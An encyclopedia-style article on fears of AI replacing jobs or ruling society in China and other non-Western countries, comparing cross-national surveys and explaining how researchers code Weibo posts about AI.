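# Fear of being replaced or ruled by AI in online discussion outside the West

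## Two fears about AI, and where people outside the West voice them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which until recently needed a person, such as writing, drawing, translating and programming. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people in most countries have argued online about what AI will do to them, and two fears keep coming back. One is that AI will take people's work, and the other is that machines will end up making the decisions that govern a society. Most research on how the public sees AI comes from the United States, Europe and a few other rich countries, although most of the world's internet users live in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

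Elowen Wu, an economics graduate in China, used chatbots throughout her studies to organise articles, outline homework and write code. In June 2026 she began an internship at an AI startup in Anhui province and suddenly felt that her AI skills were close to zero. She wrote about her anxiety on the social media platform Xiaohongshu, asking in one post, "Will I be replaced by AI?" The post appears in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, an NPR report from August 2026. Wu told the reporter that people have to keep learning about AI or risk being "left behind". She was still working towards a master's degree and had no permanent job.

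### Replaced, outdated or ruled

Wu's question expresses replacement fear, the fear that AI will take one's own job or the jobs of people like oneself. What Wu feared has already happened to Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing. His boss asked him whether AI could soon replace humans in coding, and two weeks later the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues, as Chan and Fu (2026) reported in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*. Workers often feel this fear well before they are dismissed. Chinese workers interviewed for The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) said they dreaded being replaced one day by the AI tools they now use.

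Being left behind is a different worry. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, described it to the news site Semafor as FOBO, "Fear of Being Obsolete". People with this fear expect to lose their value by failing to keep up with AI, even while still employed. Their rivals are other people, which is why a remark by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spread on the Chinese app WeChat. He said that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI itself.

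That belief gives people a reason to take a course, and more than 250,000 people in China paid for rudimentary AI classes in 2023, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The anthropologist Xiang Biao uses "last bus" to describe a state of mind in which every new opportunity looks like the final one. But learning to use AI doesn't guarantee keeping a job, which is a good reason to treat the two fears separately. Caixin Global's *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China* (2026) describes Xia Xue, an early adopter who kept up with AI but still lost the job after the employer moved to AI-generated content and hired someone cheaper.

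Fear of AI rule is the popular fear that machines will make society's decisions, whether they seize power or people hand it to them. In April 2025 the Chinese outlets Sina Finance and The Paper both ran an article about *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of American forecasters, under a headline in which a superintelligent AI takes over the world in 2027 and humans become "NPCs", video game background characters with no say in the plot. A thread about the scenario on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, drew more than 150,000 views. Some people who replied took the scenario seriously, and others dismissed it as half science fiction. Their posts are much weaker evidence of what people actually worry about than Wu's account of her own summer, because they were arguing about somebody else's forecast.

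One person can hold several of these fears at once. Știrile ProTV's *Un bărbat a fost concediat*, a Romanian news report, quotes Fei as saying that even if AI eventually proved a disaster for humanity, a worker who does not use it while everyone else does will lose their livelihood. He concluded that you therefore have to use it too. A disaster for humanity is vaguer than rule by machines, but his reasoning shows how the fears can conflict, because the fear of becoming obsolete pushes people to adopt a technology whose effect on humanity they may distrust.

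A food delivery rider is harder to place. On many platforms, an app assigns orders and sets the time allowed for each, as a supervisor used to do. The rider's job looks fairly safe from chatbots. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* counts delivery among the physical jobs that current AI tools do not directly threaten. In what it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, it puts such work at around 72% of China's workforce, against 47% in the United States. The rider also doesn't need to learn anything new to stay useful.

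The rider is living under AI rule only in a limited sense, because a company chose the software's targets and could change them. A complaint about impossible delivery times is therefore mostly a complaint about an employer. It comes closer to fear of AI rule when the rider objects that there is no human to appeal to, or expects the rest of society to be run the same way. In many posts about algorithms, it is unclear which of these the writer means, so researchers have to use judgement when sorting them.

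Other worries fit none of the three definitions. One is that heavy reliance on AI can wear down attention, memory and deep thought, which could happen even to people who have secure jobs and are governed by humans. *Tự tạo công cụ AI vì sợ bị tụt hậu*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about Chinese users who build their own AI tools, attributes this warning to Peng Kaiping, a psychologist at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

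### How psychologists separate the fears

Psychologists have built questionnaires that measure different anxieties about AI separately. The best known is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in Taiwan in 2019. Respondents rate 21 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), for a total between 21 and 147. The statements fall into four groups. The table combines descriptions of these groups from two later works, the student study *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* and the meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*. The last column gives Cronbach's alpha from Wang and Wang's study, which measures how closely answers within a group correlate and has a maximum of 1.

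| Group | Statements | What it measures | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Anxiety about learning and using AI | 0.974 |
| Job replacement | 6 | Anxiety that AI will reduce or remove the need for people's jobs | 0.917 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Anxiety about AI's risks to society, or about how little people know of its uses | 0.917 |
| AI configuration | 3 | Fear of humanlike AI systems | 0.961 |

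*AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, a study that used a Chinese translation, gives one sample statement from the learning group, "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious", and one from the job replacement group, "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job". The second is a fair statement of replacement fear. The first matches the fear of becoming obsolete only loosely, since a person can hate learning new software without believing their career depends on it.

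These fears are distinguishable but tend to occur together. Researchers test whether they are separate with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether people's answers cluster in the way the questionnaire assumes. Among the university music students, the four-group model fitted acceptably, with a comparative fit index of 0.918 out of a possible 1. But alpha for all 21 statements together was 0.964 in the original study, which is hard to reach unless people who score high on one group of statements also tend to score high on the others.

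The scale has no separate group for fear of AI rule. The two closest groups cover AI's risks to society in general and the creepiness of humanlike machines. Psychologists agree that AI anxiety has several parts, but not on how many. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults on nine dimensions and measured "job-replacement anxiety" separately from "cybernetic-revolt fear", which is much closer to the popular idea of machines taking over. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory*, a study from Beihang University in Beijing, identified eight factors from 494 questionnaires.

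A headline about "AI anxiety" may refer only to worries about work. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* used only five of the 21 statements, all from the learning and job replacement groups, so its score measures anxiety about work. But one of the five is a worry that AI "might replace humans", which a respondent could take to mean replacing workers or replacing the species.

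### The platforms

Four Chinese platforms matter most. Weibo is a public microblog similar to X, where ordinary users, celebrities and state media compete for places on a list of trending topics. WeChat, the messaging app on nearly every Chinese smartphone, also carries public articles and an index of what people search for. Searches there for "AI anxiety" peaked at over 2 million on 10 March 2026, according to StratNews Global's *China AI Anxiety Reflects the Perils of Breakneck Tech Growth*. Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) is a site for photos, short videos and personal advice whose users are mostly young, urban and female. Frustrated job hunters write about their search there under the hashtag *shiye riji*, "unemployment diary", as The Wire China (2026) reported. On Zhihu, students and professionals write long answers to each other's questions, a format that suits arguments about forecasts.

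Elsewhere the discussion is more scattered. Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, has been a major source of news and argument for Russian speakers and Iranians. X has a very large audience in Japan and active ones in India, Brazil and Nigeria, where journalists, politicians and technology workers are especially visible. YouTube comments come from the widest public, including people who would never join a debate site, but they are short and respond to the video's claims. Reddit has communities for particular countries and trades, such as those for Indian software developers, and their members tend to be young, educated and comfortable in English.

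China's government blocks all four of these foreign services. Chinese and foreign users still sometimes share a platform. London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* recounts that many American and European users registered on Xiaohongshu in January 2025, when the United States seemed about to ban TikTok, which surprised young Chinese people who had assumed that their country's internet filter worked in both directions. But a worker in Chengdu and a worker in São Paulo mostly post on different platforms under different rules, so comparing what they write always partly means comparing platforms.

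### What "non-Western" covers

"Non-Western" is a convenient label for countries outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, but some cases are disputed. Latin America speaks mainly Spanish and Portuguese, is largely Christian and inherited much of its law from Europe, so many of its people consider themselves Western. Those who exclude it from the West usually cite its poverty relative to the United States and its history as a colonised region. Russia's capital and most of its population are in Europe, but its government defines the country in opposition to the West. Israel is in Asia, but it belongs to the Western European and Others Group at the United Nations, and its technology industry is closely tied to America's. A discussion of AI fears outside the West can reasonably include all three, as long as nobody assumes they share a single non-Western outlook.

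People outside the West do not share a single outlook on AI. China and Japan are neighbours with a partly shared script, but their people talk about AI under very different conditions. In China, nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job in June 2026, and the state controls what appears online. Japan has an ageing population, a shortage of workers and a free press. A young graduate has more reason to see a capable machine as a competitor in China than in Japan. The two populations also answer survey questions about AI very differently.

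People outside research use the label too. Many in China regard warnings that AI will end humanity as "typically Western", or as a trick to slow Chinese companies down, according to a New York Times report that Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ* summarised in Russian. People who see this fear as Western may be less willing to voice it, even if they privately share it.

### Posts are not public opinion

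Online discussion reflects what some people choose to post, so it can differ widely from public opinion as measured by a representative survey. There are particular reasons to expect this in China. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) states that most Chinese social media users have stopped sharing content because of strict controls. The article gives no figure, so this is better read as an observer's judgement. Its main subject is easier to verify, which is that from December 2023 Weibo ran a chatbot that replied to users' posts, partly to make the platform livelier. Some replies to Chinese posts about AI may therefore be written by an AI.

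People also see only a selection of what is posted online. Shang, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating the anxiety emotion on consuming personalised feed in Chinese social media* that Xiaohongshu's algorithm often shows users anxiety-inducing posts, and that many keep reading them in the hope of improving themselves. Their attention gives people a reason to write more alarming posts. A feed could therefore be full of posts like Wu's even if most people in the country rarely think about AI.

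Wang Hanyang, a Chinese technology writer, told ChinaTalk that the Chinese founders and investors who attend Silicon Valley events live lives unconnected to those of average people. He said that anyone who follows the same American investors and podcasts as their foreign listener cannot represent China. English-language posts from India or Nigeria call for the same caution, because they are the easiest for outsiders to find but come from a narrow section of each country's population.

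Research on public attitudes to AI has relied mostly on surveys. Of the 251 works reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), nearly 60% used surveys and 4.4% analysed social media. The United States accounted for 28.3% of the works, China for 8.4%, Japan for 6.0%, and India and South Korea for 5.6% each. None of the eight countries the review lists as most studied is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. For much of the world, posts and news interviews make up a large part of the available evidence.

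Chinese respondents who agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may be excited about it, or they may believe that it is coming and that they must not miss out. As Asterisk points out, the usual survey questions do not distinguish between these two groups. Online posts can partly make up for this weakness.

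## What surveys across countries show, and why they seem to disagree

Workers in several Asian countries are far more likely than workers in rich Western countries to expect AI to take their jobs. For its AI Monitor 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April of that year. In Thailand, 64% thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, as did 58% in India and 52% in China, compared with 25% in the United States and 15% in Sweden.

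Although Chinese respondents were about twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to take their job, far fewer of them were nervous about AI. Ipsos also asked whether products and services that use AI "make me nervous", and 40% agreed in China, against 64% in the United States.

Another large survey seems to contradict the Ipsos results. In 2026 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 37 countries whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. In South Korea 76% expected fewer jobs, in India 29% did, and Nigerians were almost evenly split. Indians, who look very worried in the Ipsos survey, therefore look fairly relaxed in this one.

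The figures for China alone differ even more. In a University College London survey, fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents feared that finding work would get harder. According to The Star, the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing surveyed some 11,800 working professionals in 2025, and 85.5% indicated that they might face unemployment within three years because of AI. Writers can therefore cite survey data to portray Chinese people as either calm or panicked about AI.

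Much of the disagreement arises because pollsters asked different kinds of people different questions. The table compares four questions in four countries. One comes from S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), a survey of adults who use the internet. The 2025 figures for India and South Korea come from eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*, a trade press article about an earlier Pew survey. The American figure beside them comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which lists its US results by year.

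| Survey and question | China | India | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2026: AI is likely to replace my current job within five years | 52% | 58% | — | 25% |
| S&P Global, 2026: AI might replace my job | about half | two-thirds | two-thirds | about half |
| Pew Research Center, 2026: AI will lead to fewer jobs in my country over 20 years | not surveyed | 29% | 76% | 71% |
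| eWeek on Pew, 2025: more concerned than excited about AI | not surveyed | 19% | 16% | 50% |

Accounts differ on when Pew did its 2026 interviews. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports more than 50,000 respondents interviewed from February to June. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026), which reports other results from that spring's survey, gives 8 February to 13 May. Both can be right, because Pew interviewed Americans separately, from 22 to 28 June.

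### One's own job and the country's jobs

Ipsos asked people about their own jobs, while Pew asked about jobs in the whole country, and many people are gloomier about the country. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed Britain in April 2026. According to press reports, 55% of workers were not worried about their own job, while 57% of the public expected widespread unemployment. Similarly, 25% of Americans expected to lose their own job, while 71% expected the country to have fewer jobs. Many people in both countries seem to think AI threatens other people's jobs rather than their own.

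In India the pattern is reversed. More people expected AI to replace their own job (58%) than expected the country to have fewer jobs (29%). This makes sense if they think AI will destroy some jobs and create others. In China, 77% of respondents to a late 2024 Ipsos survey thought AI would lead to new jobs in their country, the highest share in the survey, according to finews.asia's *China Ranks First for AI Love*.

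One person can hold consistent beliefs that a journalist could use to support three different headlines. A programmer in Chengdu, for example, might think that AI will do her present job within five years, that it will also create new jobs, and that she will get one of them. She would be among the 52% in the Ipsos survey who expect replacement and the 77% who expect new jobs, but not among the few people in the University College London survey who feared a harder search for work.

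A question about someone's current job also leaves out people who don't have one, such as young Chinese graduates who have never had a permanent job but have good reason to worry about AI. Surveys of workers therefore miss some of the people who write most often online about AI and unemployment.

In a survey by Tencent, the company behind WeChat, nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their skills, according to ChinaTalk. This worry is close to the fear of becoming obsolete and differs from expecting to be replaced, so it is not surprising that the figure is well above the 52% who told Ipsos that replacement was likely. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people.

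### "Might", "likely" and how soon

Surveys of whether people expect AI to take their jobs can show a large gap between China and the United States or no gap, depending on the survey. In S&P Global's survey, about half of respondents in both countries agreed that AI might replace their jobs. When Ipsos asked whether this was likely within five years, about half of Chinese respondents again said yes, but only a quarter of Americans did. Many Americans seem to think that losing their job to AI is possible but unlikely any time soon, a view that seems rarer in China. The surveys also used different samples, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

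The 85.5% from the Cheung Kong survey also depends on the word "might". A respondent who thinks unemployment is very unlikely can still say that they might face it. The figure is better read as the share of professionals who could not rule out losing their job to AI than as the share who expected to lose it.

Pew asked about the next 20 years and Ipsos about the next five. More can happen in a longer period, so Pew's figures should be higher. This probably explains part of the gap between the two surveys' American figures, but it can't explain the gap in India, where Pew's figure is lower. The most likely reasons for India's lower figure are that Pew asked about the country's jobs rather than the respondent's own, that different kinds of people took part, and that many Indians told Pew they did not know.

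### Nervous, concerned and excited

The Ipsos statement about nervousness covers products and services, and Pew's question about concern covers the increased use of AI in daily life. Neither mentions work, and someone can enjoy a translation app while believing that it will put translators out of work.

The two pollsters also give respondents different answer options. Ipsos measures nervousness and excitement separately, so a respondent can agree with both. In Ipsos' 2023 survey, *AI is making the world more nervous*, an average of 52% of respondents across 31 countries were nervous and 54% were excited. Those figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% were both, and the overlap could be much larger.

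Pew Research Center asks people whether they are more excited than concerned about AI, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Comparisons that leave out the people who chose "equally" can be very misleading. In 2026, 61% of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited and 21% were mainly excited, so at most 18% can have been mainly concerned. In the United States, 52% were mainly concerned and 37% were equally both. Counting only the mainly concerned, the two countries are at least 34 points apart. Adding those who chose "equally" brings the figures to 89% for the United States and up to 79% for South Korea, so most people in both countries were at least as concerned as excited.

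China shows the same mixture in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In it, 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, but 92% accepted or approved of it and only 10% believed that its risks outweighed its benefits. So a low figure for nervousness in China does not mean that most people there see nothing to worry about. The negative outcome they had experienced most often was inaccurate results, at 62%, which has little to do with losing a job.

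### Who takes part, and who tends to agree

Ipsos mainly surveys online panels, groups of people recruited to answer questions over the internet. In poorer countries, these panels over-represent people who are urban, educated and have good internet access. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews with national samples, which should reach more farmers, labourers and people who rarely go online.

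This difference probably makes Asian workers look more threatened in the Ipsos survey than they would in a survey of the whole workforce. In an earlier edition of the Monitor, Ipsos (2024) found that people with more education were the most concerned about AI replacing their job. Pew Research Center found that in many middle-income countries, people with more education and income were also more likely to expect job losses in their country. A sample with too many office workers in Bangkok and too few rice farmers would therefore give too high a figure for Thailand, but nobody can say how much too high without asking both groups the same question.

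The Cheung Kong survey covered only working professionals. Most of China's workforce does physical work, so the 85.5% figure doesn't represent Chinese workers in general.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which may also distort the results. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it complicates comparisons between countries because it is stronger in some than in others. It might raise the figures from S&P Global, which asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed that AI might replace their jobs.

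But acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, is a poor explanation of why Chinese respondents report less nervousness about AI than Americans. If Chinese respondents were more inclined to agree, more of them would have agreed that AI makes them nervous. Correcting for this habit would lower China's 40% and widen the gap with the United States. The same habit could inflate how excited they appear, so it is safer to compare countries on a statement that people have no reason to find flattering or polite.

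### What "don't know" does to the figures

Pew let respondents say they were unsure how AI would affect jobs. In many countries about a fifth or more did so, and in some middle-income countries about four in ten or more. These people count in the total but not in the share who expect fewer jobs, so that share can be low because people are hopeful or because they are unsure.

One way to separate these is to leave out everyone who gave no substantive answer, and divide the share expecting fewer jobs by the combined share expecting fewer jobs, more jobs or little change. For India, this gives 29 / (29 + 21 + 12), or 47%. For the United States, it gives 71 / (71 + 5 + 10), or 83%. The American figures come from Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), which also includes the figures needed to repeat the calculation for 2024.

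| | Fewer jobs | Little change | More jobs | Unsure or no answer | Fewer jobs, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2026 | 29% | 12% | 21% | 38% | 47% |
| United States, 2026 | 71% | 10% | 5% | 14% | 83% |
| United States, 2024 | 64% | 14% | 5% | 17% | 77% |

India looks a lot more worried after this correction, but so does the United States. The gap between them falls from 42 points to 36, so uncertainty accounts for only a small part of it. The calculation assumes that unsure people would have answered like everyone else if pressed, which may be wrong. But even if all of the 38% of Indians without an opinion expected fewer jobs, India's share would be 67%, still below the 71% of Americans who said so.

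Most of the remaining gap comes from Indians who expect AI to create jobs. In the United States, about 14 people expect fewer jobs for every one who expects more, compared with 1.4 in India. Adjusting for missing answers will not remove this difference in outlook.

Unsure respondents also affect how summaries of the survey should be read. Pew Research Center reports that people in 34 of 37 countries tend to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rather than more. India is one of the 34 because 29% of respondents there expected fewer jobs and 21% expected more, even though most did not say they expected fewer.

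### AI "taking control"

None of the questions discussed so far is about fear of AI rule. Some people who tell Ipsos that AI makes them nervous may be thinking of machines running society, but others may be thinking of scams or their children's homework. The closest evidence comes from Public First, a British research firm that polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Six of the countries were Western, and the others were Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Singapore, South Africa and Vietnam.

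According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, slightly more than one in three respondents named the development of AI as one of their biggest worries for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The most common fears included losing human control over advanced AI systems, job displacement and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

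These answers carry some weight because people described the scenarios in their own words, without a question like "Are you worried that AI will take control?", which may suggest the idea. But GZERO gives no number for "many" and no breakdown by country, so the answers show that the fear exists but not how common it is in Nigeria or Vietnam. "Takes control" could also mean anything from a robot uprising to a bank letting software decide who gets a loan, while experts who study loss of control have a narrower set of situations in mind.

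The poll ranks countries by whether people thought AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. This doesn't show that Nigerians are less afraid of AI taking control, because someone can expect AI to do good overall and still consider a machine takeover the worst thing that could happen. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reported that more than 90% of respondents believed AI would transform the world, so the optimists did not think AI was unimportant.

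Public First did not poll China or South Korea. For China in particular, online posts are therefore a more important source on fear of AI rule than on fear of losing work, which several surveys cover.

### Does national income explain the differences?

People in richer countries are generally more pessimistic about what AI will do to society. Pew Research Center found that people worry most about job losses in countries with high GDP per capita. In countries such as Australia, South Korea and the United States, around seven in ten adults or more expected job losses. Countries rank in a similar order in the Public First poll. By 2023, Ipsos was already reporting that its surveys consistently found enthusiasm in emerging markets and wariness in high-income countries.

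Rich countries have more of the office work that chatbots can do, but that probably isn't the full explanation. If it were, Americans and Swedes would also be the most likely to expect AI to take their own job, and in the Ipsos survey they are much less likely to expect it than Thais, Indians or Chinese. The panels in poorer countries may plausibly consist largely of office workers, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 15% in Sweden and 64% in Thailand.

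People in richer countries tend to be more concerned about AI, but within many of the countries Pew surveyed, people with lower incomes and less education were more likely to be mainly concerned. The unease in Australia and Canada must therefore come from something other than personal wealth that rich countries share, such as slower growth or having more to lose from change.

South Korea doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which national income predicts both what people expect AI to do to jobs and how they feel about it. The country is rich, and its people are among the most likely to expect job losses and greater inequality from AI, yet they are among the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

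### Awareness, and the difference between young and old

How much people have heard about AI may explain this split better. Pew Research Center found that in around half of the countries it surveyed, people who had heard or read a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. In many countries, these people also tended to be more optimistic about AI in general. Among Germans, 26% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned about it, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing.

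This is a small-scale version of the puzzle of China and the United States. People who use AI every day can see that it is useful and that it could do much of their work, while people who have only heard of it may find it unsettling without knowing which jobs it affects. According to Asterisk, the University of Melbourne and KPMG study found that 88% of Chinese respondents deliberately used AI, compared with 48% of Americans. If more people in China use AI at work, as the study suggests, we would expect many respondents there to expect replacement and few to feel nervous.

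There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. People who already like AI probably read more about it, so awareness may be a result of optimism. Many people are also unsure which products and services use AI. In Ipsos's 2024 Monitor, only 52% said they knew, and in 13 of the 32 countries those who didn't know outnumbered those who did.

Answers differ by age in a similar way. Young adults were more likely than people over 50 to expect job losses in India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, as well as in several Western countries. But in 15 of the countries Pew surveyed, the older group was more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Most people who argue about AI online are young, so their posts probably contain more fear about jobs than exists in the whole population, and perhaps less of the general unease that older people report.

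### Trust and the hope of getting richer

People may be less nervous about AI if they trust whoever is in charge of it. This could help explain why people in China are less nervous, but many of the figures cited as evidence don't measure that kind of trust. In KPMG's study, for example, 68% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI itself. That is nearly the same attitude as not being nervous about it, so it can't independently explain the lack of nervousness. A test of the idea would be whether people who trust their own government to regulate AI are less nervous than people in the same country who don't.

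People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI responsibly, according to The News International. Respondents to the Public First poll thought highly of China's AI models but trusted them less, Chen reported. These results seem to conflict, but one survey asked about China's government as a regulator and the other about its companies' products. Neither shows how much people in Bangladesh or Pakistan trust their own officials.

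Hope of economic improvement is a somewhat better supported explanation for optimism about AI. GZERO Media links the optimism of developing countries to expectations that AI will drive growth and widen access to opportunities. In India, more than four times as many people as in the United States expect AI to create jobs. Even people who expect disruption can be hopeful. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, 36% expected AI to replace their job, but 37% thought it would improve their job and only 16% thought it would make it worse.

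People seem to hope for growth, but few expect it to be shared equally. Pew surveyed 37 countries, and in none of them did more than a quarter of adults think AI would narrow the gap between rich and poor. In 29 of them, the share was below 10%. An Indian respondent who expects AI to create jobs may well assume that the best ones will go to other people.

Hope can also be hard to distinguish from the fear of missing the "last bus". Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report found that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% in the United States. Asterisk attributes some of the Chinese respondents' enthusiasm to that fear.

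These differences in attitude are also older than ChatGPT. Johnson and Tyson (2020) reported that in a Pew survey of 20 countries and territories, Asian publics were generally more positive about AI than others. Chatbots and the layoffs that followed them can't have created the divide, although they may have changed its size. An explanation has to involve something already present in 2020, possibly faster economic growth or, as some writers argue, culture.

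### Changes over time

Surveys show little sign of a steady worldwide rise in fear. Ipsos reported that 52% of people were nervous about AI in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the Ipsos surveys, gives 52% again for 2025, after a dip to 50% in 2024. Ipsos changed the set of countries between surveys, so these changes may be partly due to which countries took part.

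India is an exception, as nervousness there rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since simple random samples of 500 people in each year would rarely differ by more than about six points if opinion had stayed the same. Either many Indians became more nervous or Ipsos reached a different mix of people. In 2025, only 19% of Indians told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, but nervousness could still have risen among people who remained more excited than concerned.

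The largest recent increases that Pew Research Center reports are in the West. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people mainly concerned about AI rose by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland, seven in the Netherlands, six in Hungary and four in Australia. In the United States, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points in two years. Excluding unsure respondents, that increase is about five points, because fewer people were undecided in 2026.

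Pew found that concern had risen among young adults in Brazil and Japan, though older people there were still more likely to be mainly concerned. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, found mixed evidence on how attitudes are changing and cautioned against applying its findings to other parts of the world. Pollsters have asked the same question only once or twice in many non-Western countries, so nobody can yet tell whether people there are becoming more afraid.

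## How researchers turn online posts into findings

Online posts can show what people bring up without being asked, but researchers have to make many choices to turn those posts into percentages. *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* (Gao, He and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2020) describes most of the choices behind its study of what Weibo users wrote about medical AI in 2017, including whether it could replace doctors. The results are dated, since the posts are about five years older than ChatGPT. But researchers still follow much the same procedure, and the same choices arise in Weibo studies of unemployment fear and AI ethics.

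### Choosing keywords and collecting posts

Gao and colleagues searched the public posts that 16 million Weibo users made in 2017 for those containing at least one word for AI and one medical word, and found 4,515. After reading these, they threw out 2,000, mostly because "AI" is also the Chinese word for love (爱) written in Latin letters. In other posts it meant Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program. They then analysed 2,315 posts, but 4,515 minus 2,000 is 2,515, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong or rounded.

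Nearly half of the posts that matched the keywords had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. Searches in other languages have similar problems. In Vietnamese, *ai* means "who". The Portuguese abbreviation for AI is IA, but *ia* is also a common verb form meaning "was going". A search that ignores capitalization would therefore return huge numbers of irrelevant Brazilian posts.

Keywords also miss relevant posts, which is harder to notice because nobody reads the posts that a search leaves out. Chinese users mocking AI often change one character of its name to make it read "artificial stupidity". To evade censorship, people also swap sensitive words for others that sound similar, such as "river crab" for "harmony", an ironic term for censorship. A search for the standard spelling misses both, as well as posts by people who write only that "the machine" took their job.

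Some researchers collect posts by hashtag instead. Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *How public discourse on medical AI shapes governance expectations*, gathered 12,356 Weibo posts from 2022 to 2024 under hashtags such as "Will AI doctors replace human doctors?" This avoids the confusion with love, but people who use such a hashtag are answering someone else's question, so the large number of posts about replacement doesn't show that people raised the subject unprompted.

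Findings also depend on when the posts were written. Gao and colleagues found that posts about medical AI surged after widely reported events, including the AI program AlphaGo's win over the Go champion Ke Jie. A researcher who collected Chinese posts in the week of that match and Indian posts in a quiet week could easily mistake the effect of the news for a difference between the countries.

### Removing duplicates, advertisements and bots

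Jiang and colleagues removed duplicates, advertisements and very short texts. These steps are sensible, but each can remove real opinions. If a thousand people repost the same warning about layoffs, they may all share the worry, and removing duplicates leaves only one post. Removing very short texts could discard a post that reads only "I'm scared".

Bots are hard to remove because their posts can look personal. Researchers usually look for accounts that post unusually fast or repeat the same phrases. These rules can wrongly flag an enthusiastic person, and they miss a chatbot that words every reply differently, as Weibo's own comment robot can.

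News organisations and companies post too, and their posts are neither advertisements nor spam. Gao and colleagues' examples of public discussion include a post that reads like a headline, announcing that the technology company Alibaba had signed contracts with a hospital. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the Chinese public distinctively emphasises national strategy and the digital economy when it discusses medical AI. They may be right, but they don't mention removing media or company accounts when they describe cleaning their data, and one of their topics consists of words like "index", "sector", "stocks" and "capital". Some of this emphasis probably comes from people whose job is to write about policy and markets.

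### Labelling attitudes and emotions

In the 2017 study, two researchers labelled the posts by hand. They agreed on a set of categories, separately labelled 236 posts to check that they applied the categories the same way, and then labelled the rest.

The percentage of posts on which coders agree can mislead when one label is rare. Two coders who each marked 6% of posts as negative at random would still agree on about 89% of all posts. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Gao and colleagues reported good scores of 0.80 for attitudes and 0.92 for whether AI can replace doctors. But if they checked about 236 posts for attitudes too, only about six of those would have been negative, so the score is weak evidence of how reliably they recognised negative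 posts.

Of the 956 posts that expressed an attitude, 59.4% were positive, 34.4% neutral and 6.2% negative. Only seven posts gave fear of AI technology as the reason for a negative attitude. In 95 of the 200 posts that discussed replacing doctors, the writer expected AI to replace them completely, in 65 partially and in 40 not at all.

Of those posts, 80% predicted at least some replacement, but that figure includes both hopeful and worried writers, so it doesn't measure fear of replacement. Many welcomed the prospect because they thought AI would be more accurate and would not get into conflicts with patients. Others were worried, including one who advised parents not to let their children study medicine.

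Some posts labelled neutral also express fear. One read, "AI may eradicate disease and poverty, but it may also destroy human beings." Gao and colleagues counted it as neutral because it mentioned both a benefit and a danger. This rule is reasonable for a study of attitudes to medical AI, but it would be a poor way to measure how often people mention human extinction.

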